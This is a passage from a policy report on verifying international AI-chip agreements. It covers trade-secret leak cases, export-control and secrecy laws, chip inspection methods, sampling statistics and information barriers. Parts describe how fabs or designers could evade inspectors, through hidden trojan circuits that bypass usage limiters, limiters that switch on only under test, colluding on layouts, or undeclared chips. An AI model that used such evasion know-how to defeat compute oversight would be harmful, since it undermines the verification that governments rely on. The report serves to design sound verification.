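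But CXMT did become the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, and prosecutors say Samsung's plan saved it years of work. The notebook also shows that a whole process flow, with many of its settings, can fit on 12 pages, so limiting how much paper inspectors take away would do little to protect a fab.

A competitor may need far fewer than 12 pages. At Jeon's appeal, prosecutors said that CXMT's own plan had 536 steps before it hired a specialist in ion implantation (firing charged atoms into the wafer to change how it conducts) and 615 afterwards. They used this as evidence that Samsung's technology had leaked, although the specialist's general expertise could explain some of the change. A well-informed visitor might spot a step that a chipmaker like CXMT was missing.

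#### What an engineer can work out from the machines

A machine's nameplate shows its maker and model, and suppliers publish brochures explaining what each model is for, so an engineer can often tell which method a fab uses to deposit or remove a certain kind of film. Toolmakers would also like to know which competitor's machine a fab has chosen. Chen Li-ming sought similar information, so an inspector with ties to a toolmaker would be a risk even if no rival chipmaker were involved.

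Counting the machines reveals more. The average number of times that each wafer goes through a given type of machine is roughly:

passes per wafer = N × r × u / w

Here N is the number of machines, r is how many wafers each can process in an hour, u is the share of the time they are running, and w is the number of wafers the fab starts per hour. Suppose a fab has 20 extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, each able to print 150 wafers an hour and running 80% of the time. Together they handle 2,400 wafers an hour. If the fab starts 80,000 wafers in a 30-day month, or about 111 an hour, each wafer must go through these machines about 22 times, once for each layer they print.

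Doing the same for etching, deposition and implantation machines gives a rough outline of the process flow, but not the order of the steps or any settings. The estimate is less accurate if the fab makes several products or leaves machines idle. The floor layout reveals little about that order, because fabs usually group machines by type rather than in the order that wafers visit them. It can show where there is room to expand, and perhaps which machines the fab has set aside for a new process.

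The calculation needs the number of wafer starts, which inspectors would also want for the chip count. Someone who knows that number and has seen the machines learns more than two people who each have only one of those pieces of information. An inspectorate could therefore give the two jobs to different people and forbid them to share notes. Covering the nameplates would also help, though an expert can recognise many machines by their shape.

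#### How far the theft cases apply

In 2012 evidence emerged that employees of testing-equipment suppliers had leaked display technology from Samsung and LG Display to Chinese companies, according to Son and colleagues. These employees were outsiders whose work gave them access to the technology. Inspectors who installed instruments on a production line would be in a similar position, and a chipmaker would have reason to fear them more than inspectors who only looked.

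Court cases are also a biased sample of leaks, because investigators can find photographs, downloads and notebooks but would rarely learn that a visitor had remembered something useful. Jeon's evidence doesn't show how much a visitor could remember. At the first trial, Jeon said that former Samsung engineers could have rebuilt the plan from memory, but on appeal called this impossible. The first answer suited the defence, because it implied that nobody needed to steal a document. Both answers were about engineers who had worked with the process for years, and a visitor would remember much less.

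A single escorted visit with the screens covered seems very unlikely to produce anything comparable to the stolen material. Monthly visits by the same specialist would be riskier, and an audit that checks the wafer count against the production log would be riskier still, because the thieves took records. The money on offer adds to the risk. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison*, the information in the Samsung case went to CXMT for $2 million, which would be many years' salary for an inspector.

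### When looking counts as exporting

American export law covers information as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Green-card holders don't count as foreign persons. Technology can be released through a conversation, a document, or a "visual or other inspection" that reveals it. If TSMC's fab in Arizona let a Chinese inspector read a controlled recipe, the law would treat this much like sending the recipe to China.

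The rules also apply to some fabs abroad. Showing American technology in Taiwan to a Chinese citizen is a "deemed reexport" to China. American jurisdiction could cover the settings and manuals for an American machine on a TSMC production line, even if it doesn't cover TSMC's own process.

The licensing rules cover an inspection only if it reveals technology. When BIS revised the definition in 2016, it explained that someone who merely sees equipment may not be able to learn any technology from it. A closed machine would usually reveal none, but an expert might learn some from an open one. The covers that protect a fab's trade secrets would therefore also keep much of a visit outside those rules.

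"Technology" in these rules means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Nobody could make a chip just from knowing how many wafers a fab started last month or what share of its dies worked. Export law would therefore probably let a fab disclose either figure, although both are among the secrets it most wants to keep.

#### Which chipmaking technology needs a licence

The control list covers technology for producing many advanced chips and the machines that make them. In September 2024 BIS added technology for chips with gate-all-around transistors, a design TSMC adopted for its 2-nanometre process. The new entry expressly includes process recipes. BIS made allowances for foreign employees who already worked with this technology, but these would not cover a newly arrived inspector.

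The rules cover deemed exports unevenly. When BIS tightened its rules on advanced chips for China in 2023, it left deemed exports out of some of the new licence requirements, but older national-security controls still applied to them. A fab's lawyers would have to work out which rule applied to each item on the inspection route and each inspector's nationality. That could take longer than the notice period for a challenge inspection, so an agreement would need a general exemption.

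### The exception for OPCW inspectors

Such an exemption already exists for chemical weapons inspectors. An American licence exception called GOV lets the OPCW receive, without a separate licence, controlled technology relating to a site it inspects under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The exception covers what foreign inspectors see and are told, and their later use abroad of what they learned in the United States. It also covers technology needed to train inspectors.

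The exception requires strict protection of confidential business information and excludes samples collected in the United States. The exclusion would matter for chips because inspectors might want to send a few finished processors to a foreign laboratory, and permission to look around the fab would not automatically allow this. An AI agreement would need a separate rule for samples, specifying which laboratories could receive them and what would happen to them afterward.

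The IAEA's part of the exception mainly covers equipment and software that the agency needs for safeguards. The OPCW's part is the better model because it directly covers what an inspector might learn on a visit.

An AI inspectorate could not use either part. BIS would have to write a new part and change a separate rule that restricts the use of licence exceptions for advanced chipmaking technology going to China. It could do both by regulation, but a later administration could reverse a regulation just as easily, so the other parties might want Congress to pass a law.

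The existing exception also assumes that inspectors work for an international organisation with its own confidentiality rules. Extending it to officials who report to the Chinese government would be a much bigger step, even if they visited the same rooms and asked the same questions.

### American inspectors in advanced Chinese fabs

Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted what Americans may do for advanced fabs in China, even when no American goods or technology are involved. Americans need a licence to supply or service items that they know such a fab will use to develop or produce chips, or to help someone else do so. The rule applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, with exceptions for employees of some American and allied companies. It covers fabs that make logic chips with non-planar transistors or at 16/14 nanometres or below, which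 would include any fab that made leading AI chips.

Counting wafers is not obviously any of these things. The difficult cases would arise when an inspector did more than watch. For example, an American technician might install a meter that the fab also used to run its machines more efficiently. Or the technician might notice during an investigation that the "missing" chips were scrap from a badly adjusted machine, and telling the fab about the problem could help it make more chips.

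Companies were cautious when the rule appeared. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China until it had worked out what the rule meant. American inspectors might be equally cautious if they could go to prison for misinterpreting it. A written exemption could list permitted inspection work, such as installing and repairing the agreed instruments, and forbid advice on production.

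### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's National Security Act protects a list of "national core key technologies", which includes technology for making chips at 14 nanometres or below and the related gases, chemicals and equipment. The Act makes it a crime to obtain these trade secrets improperly for a foreign power, or to disclose them without authority, with prison terms of up to 12 years. It separately punishes people who intend to use the secrets abroad, even if no foreign government is involved. The TSMC case was the first under these provisions with a company as a defendant.

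An inspection approved by both TSMC and the Taiwanese government would hardly be theft, but an engineer who told an inspector more than the approval covered might be disclosing a secret without authority. After seeing colleagues go to prison, staff would probably say as little as possible, which an inspector could mistake for evasion. The fab could name a few people to answer questions, and the government could confirm in advance that honest answers on agreed subjects were legal.

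Taiwan also restricts entry by Chinese citizens, and would have to change or waive those restrictions if an agreement included Chinese inspectors. It would take on these duties without a vote on the rules, because it would be bound by a special arrangement rather than as a member.

South Korea has a similar list of "national core technologies", which includes processes for DRAM and contract-made chips in the 30-nanometre class or finer. Reuters' *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026) reports that the court that first sentenced Jeon ruled that the leaked data was on the list. A company must get government approval before exporting a listed technology that it developed with public money, and must notify the government about others. Some listed technologies are also on a separate list of strategic technologies, which always need export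 approval. Companies must control entry to the areas where they keep listed technology.

In 2025 South Korea raised the maximum fine for leaking a national core technology abroad to 6.5 billion won (more than $4 million). It also made convictions easier by requiring prosecutors to show only that the accused knew the technology would be used abroad, rather than that they intended it to be. An employee who explains something to a foreign inspector knows that the information may leave the country, and so would want written protection before the visit.

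South Korea matters to an AI agreement mainly because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory that inspectors might want to track. A standing approval from Seoul could cover shipment and serial numbers but not the manufacturing process. It would also be easier to defend politically than a tour of the production line, especially if one of the inspectors were Chinese and the CXMT trials were still in the news.

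### China

Chinese law gives the government several ways to stop an inspection. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers scientific, technological and economic secrets as well as military ones, and requires official approval before anyone shares them with foreigners. An outsider may not know which facts about a fab are secret. For example, the output of a phone-chip line might be commercial information, while the output of a line that supplied the military could be a state secret.

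China also restricts technology exports. Its commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The Export Control Law, in force since 2020, covers civilian technology with military uses. It applies when a Chinese company provides such technology to a foreign organisation or individual. A Chinese fab could therefore be exporting technology when it answers a foreign visitor's question, as in the United States.

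China's rules on investigations might cause more trouble than either of these. Foreign organisations need approval to carry out surveys and statistical investigations there. In 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. They later fined the firm about $1.5 million for unapproved investigations. The same year, China widened its definition of espionage to include obtaining documents and data related to national security and interests. A separate law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without permission.

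In 2026 the State Council added supply-chain security regulations, which also target people who gather supply-chain information in breach of Chinese law. Tracking AI chips from the fab to packaging and on to a data centre requires gathering this kind of information. But the restriction depends on whether other Chinese laws forbid the activity, so if the Chinese government authorised an inspectorate to track chips, that would remove most of the problem.

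China already accepts chemical inspectors under a treaty it joined voluntarily, but in 2007 it blocked American equipment reviews that had been arranged with companies. A joint agreement would avoid China's objection to those reviews if it specified which facts the fab could disclose. It would also have to protect the fab's Chinese employees, who would still be there if relations broke down after the inspectors left.

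### What a treaty could remove by exemption

Most of these conflicts are fairly easy to fix in principle, since the governments that would sign the agreement also wrote the laws. The table gives a likely fix for each conflict and an objection that would remain.

| Legal obstacle | Possible exemption | Objection that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| American deemed-export rules | A licence exception modelled on the OPCW's | Chinese experts could lawfully learn from an American fab |
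| American limits on supporting Chinese fabs | A list of permitted inspection work | An inspector's questions might still help a fab find its faults |
| Taiwan's protected-technology law | Approval for named inspectors and protection for staff who answer agreed questions | Taiwan would carry the risk without a vote |
| South Korea's protected-technology laws | Standing approval to disclose agreed records | Samsung and SK Hynix would be helping to inform a market in which CXMT competes |
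| Chinese secrecy and investigation rules | Advance approval of the facts to disclose, with protection for staff | The United States would learn how many AI chips China can make |

The signatories could not waive other countries' export controls. The Netherlands and Japan have their own controls on chipmaking machines, and would have to approve the disclosure of controlled technology from those machines even if they had no fabs to inspect. A fab has also usually promised confidentiality to its toolmakers and customers, who could sue if it showed their information to an inspector. National laws could protect the fab from such lawsuits, but the toolmaker would still have lost its secret and would probably want compensation.

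An exemption should cover only the inspection itself, so that an inspector who sees a machine for an official purpose still can't legally describe it to a future employer. An agreement should also settle which courts could try an inspector who did so. Chen Li-ming was sentenced to ten years in prison, but an inspector with the same immunity as the OPCW's would face no such sentence unless the inspectorate waived that immunity. The agreement could make the waiver automatic when there was good evidence that an inspector had sold a secret, and have a panel from countries without an advanced chip industry judge the evidence.

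A government could accept all of these exemptions and still reject the engineers best qualified to inspect its fabs, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets states reject individual inspectors. It would object because the engineers might remember process secrets after they leave, and no change in export law can prevent that. The objection is weakest when the inspectors never need to see the production line.

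## Experiments on checking finished chips instead of the production line

Inspectors who only want to know whether chips have the required features may not need to see the production line, because they could test finished chips in a laboratory. Electrical tests are quick and leave the chip working, but they show only how it behaves during the test. Inspectors would need images to find out what is physically inside. Researchers have made such images with infrared light, electron microscopes and X-rays, though mostly of older chips or tiny pieces of newer ones.

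### Electrical tests and identity keys

Inspectors can check a chip's identity key with a challenge-response test. The key has two linked parts, a private one that stays inside the chip and a public one that the maker enters in a register. The inspector sends the chip a new random number. The chip uses its private key to compute a signature for that number, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. Only a device that holds the private key could produce a valid signature, and a recorded answer from an earlier test would fail because the number is new.

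The test takes very little time and reveals nothing about how the fab made the chip. However, a correct answer proves only that something holding the private key replied. If the maker kept copies of the private keys, it could put one key into two chips and register only one of them. Chips that generate their own keys would avoid this, if inspectors could confirm that they do. Inspectors should also use their own test board, because the host's board could pass the question to a different chip.

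To test a usage limiter, inspectors might load a licence for a fixed amount of computing, check that the chip stops when the licence runs out, and then try an expired licence and a forged one. A limiter that passes could still have a hidden way around it. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that a hidden circuit can have a trigger so rare that realistic testing won't set it off. If the trigger were one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second could need up to 585 years to find it. Daniel O'Loughlin of the chip designer Qualcomm warned that such circuits can get through standard testing, according to SEMI (2026). A chip could also switch its limiter on only under test conditions, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with their emissions controls.

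Electrical tests can reveal information about the process if inspectors measure too much. Speed and power consumption vary from chip to chip, and the pattern across several hundred chips would show how well the fab controls its process. A chip's record of which defective sections the maker switched off might also help an expert estimate the fab's defect rate. This estimate would be less accurate when makers also switch off good sections, as they often do to make all chips of one model match. A fab could ask inspectors to test at one fixed speed and voltage and to record only whether each chip passed.

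### Infrared images through the back of the chip

Silicon blocks visible light but lets some infrared through. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) uses this to photograph the inside of a chip with a lightly modified digital camera. The light enters through the back of the chip, where there is normally no wiring, reflects off the lowest layers of metal and returns to the camera. This works on a chip already in a finished product, as long as the package leaves the back bare. In AI processors the back usually faces the cooler, so inspectors would have to remove the cooler first.

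The wavelength of the light is about a micrometre, so the picture can show large blocks of circuitry but not individual transistors, which are far smaller. Huang explains on his blog, bunniestudios, that the picture can be used to put an upper limit on how much memory a chip contains, because even the smallest memory blocks are much larger than the finest detail the camera can resolve. Inspectors could also check that an AI chip has the declared number of processing cores, and that a block of the right size sits where the usage limiter should be. They couldn't tell from the pictures whether that block was connected to anything, but Huang proposes combining them with self-tests, which check the finer details.

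The method is cheap and reveals little about the process, but new chip designs are making it harder to use. Some of the latest chips have backside power delivery, which puts the power wiring on the back of the chip, between the camera and the transistors. *X‑Ray Assisted Device Alteration for 3DIC with Gate‑All‑Around Transistors* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that this wiring and the stacking of dies "severely limit" near-infrared access to the transistors.

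The abstract describes an alternative way to find faults. Engineers aim an X-ray beam about 1.6 micrometres wide at one spot and watch how the chip's behaviour changes. They used this method to trace a fault to a few specific circuits in an advanced chip with backside power. Inspectors might be able to check that a limiter is where the layout shows it by aiming the beam at that spot and seeing whether the limiter malfunctions. However, the X-rays gradually slow the transistors, so the fab might not be able to sell the chip afterwards.

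### Stripping a chip and comparing it with its layout

The most thorough check destroys the chip. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and describe the usual steps:

1. The laboratory removes the package with acid or a milling machine.
2. It cuts through one sample from top to bottom to see the material and thickness of each layer.
3. It takes another sample and removes the layers one at a time with chemicals, polishing or a beam of ions.
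4. It photographs each layer with a scanning electron microscope, in small overlapping tiles.
5. Software joins the tiles, lines up the layers, and identifies the wires and transistors.

Inspectors could then compare the result with the layout. Removing slightly too much of one layer damages the next, and a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip.

#### The search for 40 changes

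*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this kind of comparison finds small changes, using four chips from successive generations of manufacturing. A "red team" made ten changes at random positions in each chip's design files, because it couldn't alter chips that already existed (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*). A "blue team" then had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were. On each chip, four changes looked like an extra logic cell (a small standard circuit) where the layout had only filler, and six looked like one cell swapped for another. In total, there were 40 changes among 3.4 million cells.

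As a shortcut, the blue team photographed only the bottom layer of each chip, where the logic cells are. It reached that layer by milling into the package from the back and dissolving the silicon. Software lined up the pictures with the layout and cropped an image of each cell. To find extra cells, it looked for electrical contacts in places that should have held filler. To find swapped cells, it compared each cell with a reference picture of the same type.

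Dorschel and colleagues later ran a new method on the same pictures, comparing only the positions of the contacts in each cell. The table combines both sets of results.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells checked | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area photographed (mm²) | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Extra cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
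| False alarms for extra cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Swapped cells found, 2023 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for swapped cells, 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Swapped cells found, 2026 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms for swapped cells, 2026 | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the newest chip. The new method found every swapped cell, but on the 65 nm chip it misidentified thousands of bright specks as contacts. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together because the methods fail for different reasons.

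They also found that some cells with different functions look the same in these pictures, so better software wouldn't make the check complete. Designers can avoid this problem by leaving those cells out, which increased the area of a 28 nm processor core by only 0.013%. An agreement could require designers to leave them out of any circuit in a governance feature.

The false alarms would be manageable in an inspection. On the 28 nm chip, the 2023 method raised 360 alarms, or about 245 for every million cells, and one person could check them all in a day or two. Dust or debris affected 161 cells across the four chips, so a cleaner laboratory would help. An inspectorate should still have a second chip examined before accusing anyone.

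The size of AI chips is a bigger problem. The die in Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres. At the speed of the 28 nm experiment, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph a single layer of it. Inspectors could examine only the part that holds the limiter, which might take a day or two, but then they would miss a circuit elsewhere on the chip that bypassed it. Also tracing the limiter's connections to the rest of the chip would reduce that risk, but inspectors would have to photograph more layers, which would take longer.

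#### Newer chips

Chips at 28 nm date from around 2010, and leading AI chips are several generations newer. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on reverse engineering chips at 22 nm or below, and concluded that academic researchers don't seem able to do it for advanced processes. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart as they shrink. Academic papers probably understate what is possible, since chipmakers and commercial laboratories have better equipment and publish less. But no public experiment gives detection and false-alarm rates for anything like a current AI chip.

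Backside power delivery would also remove the blue team's shortcut, because the laboratory would have to get through the power wiring to reach the cells from behind. *Failure Analysis in Transition* (2026), an industry survey, lists access to backside power networks and to the bonded surfaces between stacked dies among the main difficulties in preparing samples. According to the survey, exposing a structure can smear it or destroy the evidence. The respondents were concerned with finding faults, but inspectors looking for tampering would have the same trouble.

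### X-ray imaging

X-rays can pass through a chip's wiring, so in principle they can show every layer without removing any. No X-ray lens is good enough to show the smallest features directly, so researchers use ptychography, in which a computer works out the picture from the way X-rays scatter. A detector records the scattering pattern from one small spot, and the machine then moves the chip slightly so that the next spot overlaps the last. It repeats this across the sample and from many angles. The overlaps give the computer enough information to find the one structure that fits all the patterns. The best results need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays.

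*The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes work on an Intel processor that cost about $50. The team cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide and published three-dimensional pictures of its wiring in 2017. To avoid cutting, they then built a machine that tilts a flat chip in an X-ray beam. *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* (Holler, Odstrcil and Guizar-Sicairos, 2019) reports using the machine on chips made with 16 nm technology, to image whole chips and take close-ups of chosen areas. As a test, the team put a small flaw into the design file for the lowest wiring layer, and comparing the file with the X-ray picture clearly revealed it. The result is encouraging, but the team tested only one flaw and already knew where it was, so the test is weak evidence of how often the method would miss a change or raise a false alarm.

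The sharpest pictures so far are in *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2024), which examined a commercial chip made with 7 nm technology. The team corrected for a wobble in the beam by taking many short exposures, and could make out individual transistors.

| Sample | Size | Finest detail | Scan time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm chip, overview | 0.3 mm square | 500 nm | 30 hours |
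| 16 nm chip, close-up | 40 micrometres wide | 19 nm | 60 hours |
| 7 nm chip, piece cut out | Under 5 micrometres wide | 4 nm | 40 hours |

The 40-hour figure comes from Physics Today (2024), which adds that an upgrade to the Swiss synchrotron could in theory cut the time to one hour. According to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, advanced chips can have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a piece 5 micrometres wide contains about 2,000 transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion.

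At the speed of the 19 nm close-up, scanning a whole H100 would take roughly 3,500 years. Levi and Aeppli hoped that better X-ray sources and optics would eventually deliver 10,000 times as many X-rays, which would cut this to about four months. A limiter 0.1 millimetres square would take 16 days at the close-up's speed and a few minutes at the hoped-for speed. Levi said in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) that after a few upgrades there would be "no real barrier" to offering non-destructive reverse engineering as a service. A year later the team, including Levi, was more cautious. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) says that such methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection and proposes scanning patterns that exploit the regular structure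 of chips.

Recent work has mostly improved the tools without moving to newer chips. *BeST* (2026) tests a new image reconstruction method on a 40 nm microcontroller, which the researchers first thinned from the back. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory machine that needs no synchrotron. It scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, compared with 240 hours with its previous detector. Such a machine would suit an inspectorate better, since few countries have a suitable synchrotron and the host might not trust those that do. But it resolved features 160 nm across, which is much too coarse to show the transistors in an AI chip.

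Packages are also hard to inspect. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) studies CoWoS, the TSMC packaging that joins many AI processors to their memory. X-ray inspection could not adequately resolve the fine wiring layers between the dies, and large solder bumps distorted the image. An ordinary X-ray machine should still be able to count the logic dies and memory stacks, which are millimetres wide, or confirm that a separate guarantee processor is in the package, and that might be enough for many agreements.

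Fabs could also supply evidence with their chips. At a workshop summarised in NIST's *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (2026), Effendi Leobandung of IBM described a non-destructive way to detect tampering using measurements taken during fabrication. This method might cover far more chips than any microscope could. But the measurements are part of what a fab wants to hide, so inspectors who read them would again be studying the production process.

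### What a finished chip reveals about the process

| Method | What inspectors can confirm | What they learn about the process | Chip usable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge-response | The identity key is present | Nothing | Yes |
| Other electrical tests | The limiter activates | Variation in speed and power, if they record it | Yes |
| Infrared imaging | Large blocks have the right size and position | Very little | Yes |
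| Stripping and electron microscopy | Cells and wires match the layout | Dimensions, materials, and the thickness of each layer | No |
| X-ray ptychography | Wiring in a small area matches the layout | Dimensions, layer structure, some materials and flaws | Not if they cut out a piece |

The two most detailed methods reveal quite a lot. Levi and Aeppli write that pictures of chips from different manufacturers were like fingerprints and "revealed much about the manufacturing processes". They could see imperfections in the connections between layers and the roughness of the copper, and they expect to identify more of the materials as the method improves. Electron microscopes can go further. PARADIM (2026), an American research facility, reports a three-dimensional picture of a gate-all-around transistor, the newest type, in atomic detail, showing where one material intrudes into another and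 where the silicon surface has tiny steps. The transistor was a test structure from early in development, studied with industry partners. Engineers use such pictures to improve a process, and a rival could use them to see which problems a fab had solved.

A finished chip doesn't show the gas flows, temperatures or times in the recipes. It only partly reveals the order of the steps. An engineer can assume that the lower layers came first, but cleaning steps and temporary films may leave no visible trace. Nobody could recover something like Samsung's 600-step plan from a microscope picture. Yield is also mostly hidden, because the failed dies never leave the fab as products.

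Much of what the pictures reveal is already for sale. Teardown firms such as TechInsights, in Canada, buy chips, cut them open, and sell reports on their dimensions, materials and circuits. American law has expressly allowed reverse engineering of chip layouts for analysis since 1984. Teardowns can also show who made a chip. In 2024 TechInsights found a die made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI processors, which exposed the shipments to Huawei through intermediaries. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that independent teardowns could also reveal a chip's performance characteristics, which would let inspectors check whether new chips were improving in forbidden ways.

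A fab that sells its chips on the open market loses little by giving some to inspectors, since its competitors can buy the same chips. This argument is weaker for chips that companies design for their own data centres and never sell, or for chips that inspectors receive before they go on sale. Inspectors would also get hundreds of chips with known production dates, which teardown firms rarely have, and measuring all of them in detail would show how the process was changing from month to month. To limit what inspectors learn, the agreement could have the laboratory image only the governance feature, delete the images after the comparison, and return or destroy the remains of the chips in front of the host.

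### Who holds the layout

These comparisons require someone to hold the chip's layout, so checking finished chips protects the fab partly by shifting risk to its customer, the chip designer. A complete layout would be more useful to a rival designer than photographs, because it avoids the errors and years of microscope work involved in photographing a chip.

Inspectors may not need the full design file. Puschner and colleagues used a reduced file that lists essentially the name and position of each cell, and they have published it along with the pictures. Such a file leaves out most of the wiring, so it wouldn't be enough to copy a chip. The governance feature could also be a standard block whose design, including its layout, is public. The designer would then have to disclose only the block's position and how it connects to its surroundings.

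For anything beyond that, the layout could stay on an offline computer at the designer's office. Inspectors would bring their pictures, run software that both sides had examined, and leave with a list of mismatches. The designer would see the pictures, which might contain the fab's secrets, but designers already know much about the process they use. Alternatively, a laboratory in a country without an advanced chip industry could hold the file under seal. The laboratory would then be a target for spies, and its staff might lack the skills to do the comparison.

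Inspectors could also compare chips with one another. They would study one reference chip thoroughly, with the designer present, and then check only that later chips looked the same. Nobody would need to hand over the layout for the later checks, but any flaw they missed in the reference chip would also go unnoticed in the others.

Whoever supplies the layout could also cheat. Puschner's red team altered the files rather than the chips, and the comparison worked because it detects any difference between the two. If a designer and a fab colluded to hide a bypass, they could put it in both the chip and the file, and the comparison would find no difference. Inspectors would need experts to review the layout itself, at least around the governance feature. The designer should also give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the file before production begins. The fingerprint reveals nothing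 useful about the layout, but it would show if anyone changed the file later.

### How many chips to test

Suppose a share d of a fab's chips lacks the required feature. The chance that one randomly chosen chip has it is 1 − d, and the chance that all n chips in a sample have it is (1 − d)^n. The chance of catching at least one bad chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − d)^n

| Share of chips without the feature | Chips to test for a 95% chance | Chips to test for a 99% chance |
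|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For 95%, inspectors need to test roughly 3 divided by d chips. This number hardly depends on how many chips the fab makes, unless the sample is a large part of the output. If a fab makes a million AI chips a year and the smallest violation that matters is Baker's threshold of 10,000, then d is 1% and 299 chips are enough. If the parties care about as few as 16 chips, the number in the draft agreement's limit, inspectors would have to test about 170,000 of the million.

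Electrical tests on 299 chips are easy, but destroying and photographing that many would be expensive and slow. At $25,000 each, they would sell for about $7.5 million, and photographing one square millimetre of each at the speed of the 28 nm experiment would take one microscope 15 months. Inspectors could test several hundred chips electrically and strip only a few to photograph. All chips from one set of masks have the same circuits, so a handful from each set would show whether the limiter was in the design, provided the fab had declared every set. If the fab printed one chip in a hundred with a secret set that left the limiter out, inspectors would probably miss those chips when photographing only a handful, and would have to rely on the electrical tests to find them.

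The formula also assumes that the test detects every bad chip. If it misses half of them at random, inspectors need 598 chips instead of 299. But the misses might not be random, because a change the microscope can't show on one chip will probably be invisible on every chip with that change. No sample would then be large enough. False alarms matter too, because a test that wrongly fails 1% of good chips would fail about three in a sample of 299.

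#### A sample the host can steer

The calculation is worthless if the fab chooses the chips, so the inspectors have to choose them, as with random selective access under the chemical treaty. The fab would first give the inspectors a list of identity numbers that it could not change later. Each side would then contribute a secret random number, and the two numbers together would determine which chips to test, so that neither side could predict the selection.

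The fab should have to deliver the chips within hours, before it has time to prepare substitutes. It might still say that a few had broken or had already shipped. If 1% of the chips are bad, a sample of 299 would contain about three bad ones, and the fab could hide the violation by reporting those three as broken or shipped. An agreement should therefore count a missing chip as a failed one unless the fab can produce the remains or say where the chip went. Inspectors could also buy some chips anonymously from ordinary sellers to check the official sample.

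#### Chips that never enter the pool

Inspectors can sample only the chips on the list. The fab in the earlier example could put the limiter in all 36,000 declared chips and leave it out of the 12,000 undeclared ones. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence of compliance unless inspectors also have a reliable count of total output.

#### Features disabled after inspection

A chip can also pass inspection at the fab and be altered later. Its owner might install new firmware that ignores the limiter, or the maker might turn off the limiter with the same kind of electrical switch that turns off defective sections. Inspectors could ask the maker to lock such switches permanently before the test and to show that the chip rejects unapproved firmware. A skilled owner might still tamper with the chip, so inspectors would need to repeat the electrical tests on randomly chosen chips in data centres.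 Those tests would not involve the fab, but the data centre's owner would have its own secrets to protect.

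## Instruments and records that give inspectors only the agreed answer

Tests on finished chips can't show how many chips a fab made. To find that out, inspectors need figures for wafer starts and scrap, which would also give them the yield. Instead, a machine could read the secret figures and show inspectors only an answer in a form both sides agreed on beforehand, such as "match" or "no match". Arms control specialists call this an information barrier.

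The host has to trust that any instrument used in a fab leaks nothing, and inspectors have to trust that the host hasn't rigged it. Either side could reassure itself by keeping the device and taking it apart, but the host would worry that the device may still hold secrets it has processed, and inspectors would worry that a host left alone with it could alter it. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) write in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* that certifying that an electronic barrier has no hidden functions is "exceedingly difficult" and may never be done satisfactorily.

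### Software that reports only listed chemicals

Chemical inspectors already use a simple barrier. Their portable instrument separates a sample into its components and records a spectrum that identifies each one. Before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, governments required the equipment to record chemicals relevant to the inspection and suppress everything else, according to *A Data Analysis Routine to Protect Confidential Information During GC-MS Analysis* (McGuire and Martin, 1997).

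BIS explained in 2006 that a program called AMDIS compares each spectrum with the OPCW's own library. It treats a chemical as identified if the match is better than 80%, and the final result shows only the chemicals that inspectors were looking for. The instrument can detect a listed chemical at 1 to 10 parts per million but can't measure how much of it there is.

Both sides can also check the result. The company can analyse a sample from the same place beforehand, with only its own government's escorts present, so that it knows what to expect. Inspectors run a test mixture of known chemicals through the instrument at the start and end of the day. They divide each sample into eight portions and keep most of them in reserve in case of a dispute. A chip count could use similar checks. The fab could run the calculation privately first, and inspectors could test the device on practice records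 with known errors to make sure it catches them.

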